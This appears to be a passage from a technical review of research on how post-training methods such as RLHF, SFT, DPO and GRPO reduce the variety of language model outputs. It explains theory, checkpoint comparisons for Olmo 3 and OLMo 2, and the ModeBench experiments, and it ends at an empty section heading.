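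Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, trace part of the problem to the reference model. Even training on a reward model that represents the raters perfectly will not reproduce their split. When the coefficient is 1, the optimum multiplies the raters' odds by the reference model's odds. If the reference model favours "stay" by 99 to 1 and raters prefer "go" by 70 to 30, the trained model still favours "stay" by about 98 to 2. In the extreme case, which they call preference collapse, the reference model never gives a particular answer, and training cannot introduce it however strongly raters prefer it.

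Xiao and colleagues checked whether reference models are this lopsided by sampling pairs of responses from two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and comparing the probabilities within each pair. One response usually had nearly all of the pair's combined probability. They suspect length is the cause, since a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and shrinks with every token added. This makes the result weak evidence about viewpoints. A long response in favour of going can be far less probable than a short one in favour of staying even if the model recommends going and staying equally often, because there are many more possible long responses.

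Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus of weight 1, so that training maximises the average of r(y) − log π(y). The optimum is then proportional to e^r(y). With two answers, this matches the raters' split exactly. But most possible token strings are gibberish, and the reward model doesn't score them low enough. OPT-1.3B trained this way had a perplexity of 2,344, against about 7 with the KL penalty. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step.

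A second version applies the entropy bonus only to responses to which the reference model assigns a reasonably high probability, and keeps the KL penalty for the rest. It reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences, measured as a KL divergence over pairs of responses, from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. Much of the mismatch remained, and even a model that matched the reward model perfectly would reproduce the reward model's errors about people's preferences.

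### High average satisfaction without variety

A concentrated model might still serve people well on average. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures how well by dividing the highest achievable average utility by the average utility the trained model delivers. This ratio, called distortion, is 1 when the model does as well as possible and 2 when users get, on average, half the utility they could have had.

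Suppose 60 users value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0.9, while 40 users value A at 0 and B at 1. B has the higher average, 0.94 to 0.60, so a model that always gives A has a distortion of 1.57. Whether the users' comparisons reveal that B is better depends on how decisively they choose. The Bradley–Terry model multiplies each user's utility gap by a parameter, then converts the result into a probability of choosing each answer. If the parameter is 10, the 60 users sometimes choose B, and A wins 44 per cent of comparisons. If it is 20, they choose A more reliably, and it wins 53 per cent. The reward model then scores A higher, because the comparisons no longer reflect how much more the 40 users care. With a small KL coefficient, training then concentrates the model's answers on A.

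According to *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, the 2025 paper showed that distortion can grow exponentially with this parameter. They attribute this growth to a mismatch between the distribution that produced the compared answers and the reference model in the KL penalty. For RLHF with capped rewards and no mismatch, they prove that distortion grows only in proportion to the parameter, which is the best possible rate up to a constant factor. In a typical regime with a mismatch, distortion also grows with the largest log-ratio between the two distributions. A developer who reuses comparisons of another model's answers would have this mismatch.

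The reply defends RLHF as a way to raise average utility, but a model can lose all variety and still have high average utility. In the example, the model with a distortion of 1 always gives B, so the 60 users never see the answer they slightly prefer.

### Competition between equally good answers

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that without the KL penalty, the objective does not include the base model. If a checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, every mixture of correct answers then gets the maximum score, so the mixture the model ends up with depends on the path training takes.

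Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this in a simplified setting. The model chooses among a few outcomes, and each outcome has its own adjustable number, called a logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating and normalising them. Training follows the exact gradient of expected reward. An outcome's advantage aᵢ is its reward minus the current average, and the gradient for its logit is pᵢaᵢ. The factor pᵢ appears because a model reinforces an outcome only as often as it produces it. For any two outcomes, therefore,

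$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j$$

Suppose a model gives two correct answers with probabilities 0.4 and 0.2 and a wrong one with probability 0.4. The average reward is 0.6, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.4. But the logit of the more common one rises at a rate of 0.16 and the other's at 0.08, so the gap between them widens. The middle column of the table shows what the equation gives as training continues. The right-hand column shows the result if the correct answers keep their 2:1 ratio.

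| Share of the wrong answer | Shares of the two correct answers under the equation | Shares if the ratio stays 2:1 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% and 20% | 40% and 20% |
| 10% | 69% and 21% | 60% and 30% |
| 1% | 88% and 11% | 66% and 33% |
| 0.1% | 96% and 4% | 67% and 33% |

When two answers are both correct, the pressure separating them equals the difference between their shares times the share of wrong answers, so it fades as the model improves. The ratio of their shares ends up growing roughly as the square root of training time. If every answer is correct from the start, all advantages are zero and the shares don't change. The equation therefore supports a weaker conclusion than Sinha and colleagues' claim that collapse is inevitable and exponentially fast, whatever the exploration strategy, regularisation or algorithm.

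Collapse also depends on which numbers the gradient adjusts. The replicator equation, the standard model of selection in evolutionary game theory, is

$$\frac{dp_i}{dt}=p_i\,(r_i-\bar r)$$

where r̄ is the average reward. It also raises expected reward, but here the log-ratio of two answers changes at the rate rᵢ − rⱼ, which is zero for two correct ones. The example then ends at 67–33. The objective is the same, so expected reward alone can't be what eliminates the second correct answer.

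This difference has produced opposite predictions about GRPO. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) models it with the replicator equation and finds that correct answers keep their shares relative to one another. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) uses a gradient on logits, which introduces an extra factor of probability, and finds that the correct answer with the highest initial share takes over. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) supports the first prediction for an ideal update, one that maximises reward with a penalty for distance from the current model, because this update multiplies the probabilities of equally rewarded answers by the same factor.

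All of a real network's answers depend on the same weights, so it has no separate logit for each answer and cannot freely make ideal updates. In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) therefore measure how much a small update that reinforces one written-out solution also raises the probability of another. They define a strategy as a group of solutions that respond alike to such updates. They tested this definition on correct solutions by Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to problems from the MATH-500 benchmark. Solutions using the same method mostly reinforced each other, while solutions using different methods had weak or negative effects on each other.

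From this they prove that GRPO and two related algorithms concentrate on a single strategy with high probability. The proof assumes that the learning rate, answer length and other settings are in particular proportions, and that accuracy stays strictly between 0 and 1. They also prove that a fixed KL penalty fails to prevent this when the reward gap between strategies is large enough relative to the penalty's coefficient. This second result is the same Gibbs calculation as before, and it doesn't apply to strategies with equal rewards.

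When rewards are equal, a KL penalty protects variety at the optimum. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, use the fact that this penalty makes the objective strongly concave in the model's probabilities, so it has only one optimum. By the Gibbs formula, every answer the reference model can give keeps some probability at that optimum. In the example, the correct answers split 67–33 for any small penalty coefficient. An entropy bonus without a reference model would split them 50–50.

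Sinha and colleagues state that their equation holds with or without a KL penalty as long as the objective remains expected reward, but adding a penalty changes the objective. They are more careful in their closing summary, where they claim only that probability-weighted updates contribute to collapse.

This protection is limited in practice. Training may stop long before a weak penalty has restored the ratio, and some developers don't use a penalty. For example, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) leave it out of GRPO in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, as several earlier studies did.

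A model can also come to favour an answer because more paths lead to it. Sinha and colleagues used GRPO with an entropy bonus to train a model to move through a grid with two equally rewarded end points, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. The model found both early on but eventually chose the first almost every time. If it had spread probability evenly over the paths, it would have reached the second 17 per cent of the time. When the researchers divided each reward by how often its outcome occurred, the model continued to reach both end points.

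Ahmadi, Parthasarathi and Cui (2026), in *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL*, describe the same feedback in diffusion language models, which produce text by gradually filling in masked tokens. The reward depends only on the finished text, so two paths to the same answer earn the same reward. But training reinforces only the paths it samples, so a path that comes up slightly more often early on gets more reinforcement. The paper also proves that the finished solutions can't be more varied than the paths that lead to them, so a model that always follows one path gives only one solution.

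### Drift from finite samples

Even if the average update keeps the probabilities of two correct answers at 2:1, individual updates shift that ratio. GRPO estimates each update from a small group of samples, which may by chance contain too many of one answer. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar show that, when the steps are small, this noise has the same form as in the Wright–Fisher model of genetic drift, with the number of samples in the batch in place of the population size. Nothing restores the original ratio, so it drifts until one answer or a small group of answers dominates.

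Step size matters as much as the number of samples. If the model moves a fraction h of the way towards the mix of answers in a group of n, the variance per step is h²p(1 − p)/n, the same as in a Wright–Fisher population of n/h² members. Groups of 8 and steps of one tenth correspond to a population of 800, and expected pairwise diversity halves in about 550 steps. With groups of 64, it halves in about 4,400.

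Under GRPO's weighting, drift depends on how hard the problem is. A group in which every answer is correct has no effect, so drift stops on problems the model always solves. It should be fastest on hard problems. If only two of eight answers are correct, both get a large weight, and when the ratio between the two methods is 2:1, there is a 56 per cent chance that both answers use the same method. But a training run returns to each problem only a few times, so drift would do real damage only if it carried over from one problem to the next, for instance as a growing tendency to use algebra.

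Repeated training runs could tell the competing accounts apart, just as repeated experiments can distinguish selection from drift in an evolving population. The accounts predict the following for two correct answers that start at a ratio of 2:1.

| Account of training | What happens to the ratio | Which answer takes over in repeated runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient on separate logits | Grows steadily | The more common one, every time |
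| Replicator equation | Stays at 2:1 | Neither |
| Replicator equation with finite samples | Wanders until one answer is left | The more common one in two thirds of runs |
| KL penalty, trained to its optimum | Returns to the reference model's ratio | Neither |

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar also predict that STaR, which trains a model on its own correct solutions, will make the model collapse onto the most common solution even without noise. They predict that DPO will even out the probabilities of the preferred answers, but not necessarily those of different methods, since many of the answers may be rewordings of the same method.

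Both predictions depend on how one models an update. A model that fitted its own correct solutions perfectly would reproduce them at 2:1, and neither would become dominant. The prediction for DPO concerns equally correct answers. If raters favour one of them, DPO has the same optimum as RLHF and the 55–45 calculation applies.

Drift also lowers entropy on average, although each answer's expected share stays the same. If two answers start at 50–50 and a random step moves them to either 60–40 or 40–60, the expected share is still 50 per cent, but entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.97 in both cases. Huang, Yan and colleagues prove a general version for a model that repeatedly trains on its own samples with the same reward for every sample. The proof requires entropy to be concave along each step, meaning that the average entropy of two points is no higher than the entropy midway between them. This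 isn't guaranteed for a network's weights. By the theorem, entropy should also fall on average when every sample gets a reward of −1, even though this punishes common answers most often and so might be expected to raise entropy. They tried this and report seeing the sudden drops that the theorem implies.

Trained networks do not copy their samples exactly either. Gilestro found that networks which generate sequences gave some probability to items they had never seen. These networks lost variety more slowly than the Wright–Fisher model predicts and preserved spurious variants.

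### Entropy during training

Developers can't easily count modes during training, but they can measure the entropy of the model's next-token distribution. Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, derived a formula for how one update changes it. To first order, raising each token's logit by δz changes entropy by minus the covariance between log π and δz. For the ordinary policy gradient this gives

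$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(a),\;\pi(a)A(a)\big)$$

where η is the step size and A(a) the advantage of token a. Entropy falls when the tokens the model already favours are also the ones that earn more than average. This is common in a competent model, because its confident choices are often right.

Cui and colleagues also fitted a curve to the relation between entropy H and benchmark performance R during training:

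$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b$$

The positive constants a and b depend on the model and the data. On this curve, performance rises as entropy falls, up to a maximum of b − a at zero entropy. A run whose entropy falls to near zero early has therefore made nearly all the progress it will make. The curve was fitted to runs that did nothing to preserve entropy, so it doesn't show that a model has to give up variety to improve.

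Wang and colleagues show that when training reinforces a token by raising only its logit, the entropy H increases if the token's probability is below e^(−H) and decreases otherwise. For the base model's four kinds of advice in the job example, this threshold is 28 per cent, so reinforcing "stay" at 40 per cent or "go" at 30 per cent would lower entropy.

A full GRPO step also lowers the logits of the alternatives, so entropy falls only if p(H + log p) for the reinforced token exceeds its average over the distribution. In the job example, reinforcing "go" now raises entropy, and only reinforcing "stay" lowers it.

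These results describe single steps, and Huang, Yan and colleagues argue that they don't establish what happens over a long run, where entropy can rise after some updates and still fall on average. The two analyses are compatible. Wang and colleagues show that the first-order changes average to zero if every sample has the same weight, while the decline that Huang, Yan and colleagues prove comes from second-order terms. Wang and colleagues treat those terms as negligible because a single step changes the logits by only about a millionth. With steps that small, the decline would be too small to notice in any realistic run. But a network's weights are shared, so one step can change the probability of a long answer by much more than this, and how much has to be measured.

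Changes in entropy are also a poor guide to whether correct answers are disappearing. When a model gives two correct answers with probabilities 0.4 and 0.2 and a wrong answer with probability 0.4, the covariance in Cui and colleagues' formula is −0.013. Entropy therefore rises at first, because the model is giving the common wrong answer less often, but the ratio of the two correct answers is already moving away from 2:1. Conversely, a model that drops its wrong answers and keeps the correct ones at exactly 2:1 ends with lower entropy but has lost nothing useful.

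### Where the comparison with evolution holds

The comparison is exact in places. The replicator equation describes both selection and an idealised form of reinforcement learning, and Wright–Fisher noise describes sampling in both. Rad and colleagues also find that reinforcement learning with a checker can't create a kind of solution that the model never samples, just as a lost type can't return without mutation. The KL penalty resembles an inflow from outside because it keeps pulling the model towards a fixed source. It can restore a type only to its share in that source, which may be tiny.

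But a language model is a probability distribution, and its "population" exists only while training draws samples. An answer with a probability of one in a million would be absent from almost any real population, whereas the model can still produce it, and a change in the reward or the prompt could make it common again. The model also cannot keep its answers in separate lineages, as deterministic crowding does, because they all share the same weights.

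All the theorems above concern the distribution of answers to a fixed prompt. They explain default collapse but don't show whether changing the prompt can still change the answers (steerability), which matters most for pluralism. Shared weights could spread the loss of variety to other prompts, or training on varied instructions could prevent it.

Exploring more, the usual remedy for premature convergence, would not help in the 55–45 example. Even a perfect search would find the 98–2 model, because that is what the objective rewards, so distributional pluralism would fail at the true optimum. A model with almost no variety between its answers can still be pluralistic in the Overton sense. If raters gave the highest scores to a reply that fairly set out all four kinds of advice, the optimal model would give that reply almost every time.

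## Comparing released checkpoints before and after each training stage

Some developers publish a copy of their model, called a checkpoint, after each stage of training. A researcher can give every checkpoint the same prompts, sample several answers to each, and see which stage makes the answers more alike. This tests whole trained networks, whereas the theorems above concern one prompt and simplified updates. But developers usually change the data along with the training method, so a drop in variety between two checkpoints could come from either.

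### A collapse blamed on the wrong method

The comparison also depends on knowing how the developer trained each checkpoint. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a forum post from the AI safety company Conjecture, was wrong about how OpenAI had trained the model it examined, text-davinci-002. When asked "are bugs real?", this model nearly always replied that there is no one answer, often giving its next token a probability above 99 per cent. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97, while the older model davinci chose fairly evenly. The reply about bugs usually ended with the same line even after a sentence in the middle was rewritten. Raising the temperature, which flattens the probabilities before sampling, didn't restore the variety, as the output changed little at 1.4 and became nonsense at 1.9.

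The post's original title attributed mode collapse to RLHF. A correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, reported that OpenAI had not used RLHF on this model. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, an early 2023 reply also from Conjecture, reported that OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples, a form of SFT. It also found that text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, showed no preference for 97 on the same prompt. Across four prompts, the base model did not have consistently higher entropy than the two fine-tuned models.

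Commenters objected that davinci was not the base model of either model, and the reply's author added the correct one. Another objection was that next-token entropy can stay high even when every story a model writes ends with a wedding party. The author agreed that the phenomenon is hard to measure. The exchange is therefore weak evidence about RLHF in either direction, but it suggests that SFT can narrow a model's answers without reinforcement learning.

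### RLHF compared with SFT on summaries

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) trained their own summarisation models for *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, so there was no doubt about the training methods. They started from LLaMA 7B, ran SFT on Reddit posts with summaries, and then ran RLHF with a KL coefficient of 0.05. For each of 500 posts, they sampled 16 summaries from the SFT model and 16 from the RLHF model.

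The RLHF summaries were much more alike in both their word sequences and their embeddings. A third measure, based on a classifier that judges whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, showed no meaningful difference. Summaries of the same post shouldn't contradict each other anyway, so this result is a poor guide to what happens to stances.

Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike after RLHF. This didn't happen when Kirk and colleagues left the SFT model unchanged and used the reward model only to pick the best of 16 samples. The reward model's scores alone therefore don't explain this loss of variety.

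They also tried a larger KL coefficient. By the Gibbs formula, this should move the optimum back towards the SFT model's spread of answers, but in the experiment it lowered both the quality and the variety of the summaries. A larger penalty is therefore not a dependable way to keep variety.

Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful differences in diversity on general instructions, perhaps because their measures suit short outputs. They also didn't measure the base model's diversity, so their result isolates the effect of RLHF but doesn't show how much variety SFT had already removed.

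Comparing only a base model with its finished version can't separate the effects of SFT from those of reward-based training. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (2024) found that Llama 2 13B wrote book reviews almost as varied as real ones from Goodreads, and that the chat version's reviews were much less varied. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2024) measured each step and found that SFT and reward-based training affect the variety of next-token predictions and of whole outputs differently.

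### Thirteen checkpoints of Olmo 3

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, made the most detailed comparison, using 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters. Apart from the base model, they belong to three lineages:

- Think (three checkpoints) learned from about 2.3 million worked solutions written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and then went through DPO and RLVR.
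- Instruct (three checkpoints) went through the same kinds of stages, but its SFT data had no written-out reasoning and came from more sources, including several GPT models.
- RL-Zero (six checkpoints), the route that skips SFT and DPO, used different rewards for mathematics, code, following instructions and general use.

The reinforcement learning stages used a version of GRPO without a KL penalty. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, with about 500 prompts for most tasks. They removed Think's written-out reasoning before measuring anything, so the results cover only final answers. Their main measure was the average embedding distance between answers to the same prompt. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the tasks.

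| Lineage | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss came before reinforcement learning, and in Think the last stage restored a little variety. But the averages combine tasks with very different results. The next table gives the embedding distances themselves for five tasks.

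| Task | Base | Instruct after SFT | Instruct after DPO | Instruct, final | Think, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM (contested topics) | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| WritingPrompts (stories) | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| XSum (news summaries) | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

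Reinforcement learning had little effect on diversity except on GSM8K. In the Instruct lineage, DPO raised diversity on these problems by 21 per cent of the base level, and reinforcement learning then lowered it by 37 per cent, far more than on any other task. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the fall to the reward concentrating probability on the dominant correct strategy, as the logit-gradient account predicts. Embedding distance can't confirm this explanation because it doesn't identify strategies.

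On PRISM, both finished models lost 78 per cent of the base model's diversity, and nearly all of that loss had occurred by the end of SFT. Think lost 79 per cent on TruthfulQA, which Karouzos and colleagues also count as a value-laden task. But TruthfulQA asks about misconceptions, so the loss of variety is a problem there only because the models did not become more accurate. On one try, the base model answered 10 per cent of the questions correctly, Think 9 per cent and Instruct 8 per cent. With 16 tries, the base model answered 29 per cent correctly at least once, and the finished models about 19 or 20 per cent.

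Whether Think's stories were more varied than the base model's depends on the measure. Their wording was far more varied, scoring 0.80 against 0.23 on a measure of distinct word sequences, but their embeddings were much closer together. A language model judge preferred the stories of both finished models to the base model's about 97 per cent of the time. The stories of the RL-Zero models, which kept nearly all their variety, won only about half of their comparisons.

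### Separating the effects of the stages

Each stage starts with the variety the previous one left. Think had 38 per cent of the base model's diversity when DPO began, so DPO could not have removed much more. Instruct had 62 per cent at that point and lost more than a third of it during DPO. Instruct was down to 39 per cent when reinforcement learning began, so its five-point loss in that stage was about an eighth of what remained. Each checkpoint also comes from a single training run, and chance could account for changes of this size.

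Instruct's SFT figure needs more careful interpretation because its SFT run started from the Think SFT checkpoint instead of the base model. Diversity at that checkpoint was already 62 per cent below the base, and the second round of SFT raised it to 38 per cent below, so SFT can increase variety as well as reduce it.

Karouzos and colleagues suspect that Think's steep fall in variety came from using data from only two teacher models. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests another explanation, that models overfit the common patterns in small, curated datasets and neglect rare ones. Think's dataset was large, at 2.3 million examples, so the narrow choice of teachers is the more plausible cause. But the Think and Instruct data also differed in their mix of tasks and in whether they included written-out reasoning. Confirming the cause would require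 a training run that changed only the number of teachers.

Reasoning before answering might itself make answers more alike. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues forced the Think models to skip their reasoning. Diversity stayed low on every task except summarisation, which supports their view that the loss is mostly in the trained weights. In their figures, however, it rose substantially on all three summarisation tasks, although they report that it never recovered. On Reddit posts, for example, it rose from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. The summaries also got much worse, so some of the added variety may come from their lower quality.

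The RL-Zero runs are the best evidence on reinforcement learning alone, because they began with all of the base model's variety. They kept 93 per cent of it, but this may be because they changed the base model much less than the other training did. On GSM8K, the RL-Zero models answered 50 to 61 per cent of problems correctly on one try, compared with 56 per cent for the base model, 80 for Instruct and 93 for Think. The comparison doesn't show how much variety would remain if reinforcement learning raised a base model to Think's accuracy without SFT.

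These runs don't test RLHF either, since their rewards were verifiable. The DPO results are more relevant to RLHF, because the two methods have the same optimum. Together with Kirk and colleagues' summaries, they suggest that training on preferences narrows a model's answers when enough variety remains after SFT.

A second model family shows a similar order of losses. *I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) compared the four released stages of OLMo 2 7B without using embeddings. It put ten answers to the same prompt one after another and measured how well a separate base model, Qwen2.5-3B, could predict the last answer from the other nine. If the answers are alike, the last one is easy to predict. The score multiplies the remaining surprise, meaning how hard the last answer still is to predict, by a measure of plausibility so that gibberish doesn't count as diverse.

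| Prompts | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions (150) | 0.481 | 0.329 | 0.286 | 0.281 |
| Prompts chosen for having many good answers (39) | 0.481 | 0.369 | 0.312 | 0.303 |

SFT accounts for about three quarters of the total fall on general instructions and RLVR for under 3 per cent. Some of the loss at SFT may be stylistic, because the predicting model can pick up a shared format as well as shared content. Khoriaty and colleagues also limited answers to 100 tokens and cut them to equal length, so their score doesn't reflect views that appear late in a long reply.

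Both families come from the Allen Institute for AI, and both models have 7 billion parameters. Much larger models, or models from developers who use more reinforcement learning, could lose their variety at a different stage.

### Removed errors and longer answers

All of these figures count mistakes and irrelevant text as variety, so a model that produces less of either appears to lose variety. A finished model might also combine in one long answer what the base model spreads over several short ones. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that these two changes explain most of the apparent narrowing.

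One study compared Llama 2 7B with its chat version on 434 contested yes-or-no questions and 50 open-ended requests, such as how to manage one's time better. On the contested questions, the chat model's answers shared about twice as many words with one another as the base model's did. They were about eleven times as long, and GPT-4 rated their helpfulness at 4.8 out of 5, compared with 2.2 for the base model's answers.

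Lake and colleagues tested whether the chat model had lost anything useful by drawing five base-model answers to each open-ended request. GPT-4 rated how helpful each one was and how much of its content also appeared in the chat model's answer. Base-model answers with content missing from the chat answer tended to be unhelpful, and the helpful ones mostly contained material the chat answer also covered.

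They also sorted the answers to the contested questions by stance. Most of the base model's answers took a side, "yes" or "no", while the chat model mostly presented both sides, consistently across repeated samples. In the terms of Sorensen and colleagues' roadmap, the chat model lost distributional pluralism and gained Overton pluralism. An embedding measure would detect only the loss, because a hundred answers that summarize the same arguments in similar ways have similar embeddings.

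This is a serious objection to reading every fall in diversity as a loss of viewpoints, but the evidence for it has gaps. Five samples will usually miss a stance that appears in one in a hundred of the base model's answers. The judge, GPT-4, is also a post-trained model, and its standard for a helpful answer may be similar to the chat model's. An answer that presents both sides also isn't always an improvement. The contested questions include one about dinosaurs on Noah's Ark, where giving both sides equal weight would be false balance.

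Lake and colleagues also showed that a few well-chosen examples in the prompt can make the base model answer much like the chat model. Steerability depends more on whether a prompt can make the chat model produce the base model's range of answers.

Karouzos and colleagues tested the part of the objection about errors on six tasks where a program can mark the answers. They measured embedding distance among all 16 answers and among only the correct ones. If training had removed only errors, the distance among correct answers would not have fallen. The last column below shows the fall among correct answers divided by the fall among all answers, calculated from their figures.

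| Task | All answers, base → Instruct | Correct answers, base → Instruct | Share of the fall not explained by errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions with checkable rules) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| MATH, algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| MATH, geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
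| HumanEval (short programs) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

Removing errors therefore explains nearly all of the fall on HumanEval, but less than half of the fall on the other five tasks. Only 1.6 per cent of the base model's single attempts at HumanEval problems succeeded, so most of its variety there was failed code. Karouzos and colleagues give 38 per cent for MBPP in their text, but their tabulated values for the finished models imply 62 per cent for Instruct and 65 per cent for Think.

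The two sets of correct answers aren't perfectly comparable, because each model's figure covers only the problems it solved at least twice, which for the base model are mostly the easier ones. If easier problems have fewer kinds of solution, the table understates how much variety among correct answers disappeared.

Correct answers can also differ only in wording, so Karouzos and colleagues compared the structure of correct programs. On MBPP, the structural distance between them fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.69 in Instruct and 0.59 in Think. On HumanEval, it was 0.59 in both the base model and Instruct, and fell only to 0.53 in Think. Like the embeddings, these results indicate that the narrowing was real on MBPP and slight on HumanEval.

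Variety among correct answers is useful in practice because people often sample a model several times and take the most common answer. When the wrong answers differ from one another, the correct answer is more likely to be the most common. On the algebra problems, the RL-Zero model trained on mathematics and the Think model without its reasoning were both right about 49 per cent of the time with a single sample. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were about twice as diverse, and voting raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for the Think model.

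During Instruct's reinforcement learning stage on GSM8K, the distance among correct answers fell from 0.137 to 0.074 while accuracy rose only from 77 to 80 per cent, so the removal of errors can't explain the loss of diversity. After longer training on code, one RL-Zero model solved HumanEval problems on 67 per cent of single tries, up from 1.6 per cent. Its answers as a whole were slightly more diverse than the base model's, but the distance among its correct programs was 0.071, compared with 0.123 for the base model. These two averages cover different problems, so they are only weak evidence that RL-Zero's high overall diversity can hide narrowing among correct answers.

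The decomposition can't be applied to PRISM, because no program can mark an opinion as correct. It also doesn't test whether finished models combine several views in one answer. The 78 per cent fall on PRISM could mean that the models give one recommendation or nearly the same balanced survey every time. The contradiction classifier doesn't show which. It found slightly fewer contradictions in Instruct's answers than in the base model's and almost as many in Think's, but Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether Think's contradictions were different stances or incoherence. To find out which views disappeared, a researcher would have to sort each checkpoint's answers by stance, as Lake and colleagues did for Llama 2.

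## Training experiments on problems with several correct answers

Answers are easier to sort by kind when a problem has several correct answers that a program can tell apart, such as a map with six valid colourings. A checker gives all six the same reward, so if training concentrates a model on one of them, neither raters' tastes nor the removal of errors can explain this. Researchers who run the training themselves can also keep the data and the starting checkpoint fixed.

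### ModeBench

*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai et al., 2026) introduced ModeBench, a set of problems with several correct answers, drawn from five domains. Its checker runs each answer and returns either a failure or a label for the answer's solution mode.

| Domain | Task | Two correct answers are different modes if they have different | Average known modes, easiest level |
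|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | Fill in missing colours so that linked points never match | Colourings | 6 |
| Countdown | Combine given numbers to reach a target | Calculations, ignoring the order within a sum or product | 5 |
| Python factors | Write a one-line function that returns a factor of each of four numbers | Lists of returned factors | 229 |
| MathIR | Solve an equation by picking steps from a menu | Sequences of intermediate equations | 5 |
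| PantryPlan | Choose ingredients for a snack within nutritional limits | Sets of ingredients | 18 |

For example, in one Countdown problem, the goal is to make 18 from the numbers 3, 6 and 9. The answers 3 + 6 + 9 and 9 × 6 ÷ 3 are different modes, but 6 × 9 ÷ 3 is the same mode as 9 × 6 ÷ 3. In the Python domain, two functions that return the same factors are the same mode, no matter how different their code looks.

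The main measure is pairwise diversity among correct answers, 1 − Σq², where q is each mode's share of the correct answers. The calculation excludes wrong answers, so higher accuracy doesn't lower a problem's diversity. Higher accuracy can still change the average, because the average includes only problems with at least two correct answers.

The team trained a separate model for each domain on 384 problems, going through the set eight times and sampling 16 answers per problem on each pass. They tested each model on 128 new problems of the same kind and used five random seeds. The three training algorithms were GRPO, Dr. GRPO (a variant that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation) and MaxRL, which gives each correct answer more weight when few answers in its group are correct.

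Correct answers from Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, became less varied in 14 of the 15 combinations of algorithm and domain. The largest change was in Python. Before training, the model solved 73 of the 128 test problems in more than one way, and after training with Dr. GRPO it did so on as few as 22.

A model with 0.5 billion parameters lost about 99 per cent of its average pairwise diversity under GRPO and Dr. GRPO, compared with 51 to 65 per cent for two larger models. When the small model answered a Python problem eight times, its answers were nearly always all different at the start of training, but they were identical by the end of all five Dr. GRPO runs.

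The team also tried several learning rates, batch sizes and entropy bonuses, and picked the most accurate combination for each domain. An even spread over the known modes would give a pairwise diversity above 0.8, but these combinations gave only 0.05 on graph colouring and 0.09 on PantryPlan, so poor tuning doesn't explain the low diversity.

Sampling helps to explain which modes disappear, because training can reinforce only the correct answers that are sampled. In a group of 16 samples, an answer with a probability of 20 per cent appears at least once 97 per cent of the time, but one with a probability of 1 per cent appears only 15 per cent of the time. This favours correct answers that were common at the start, an effect that Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) call selection bias in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*.

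### Seven frontier models

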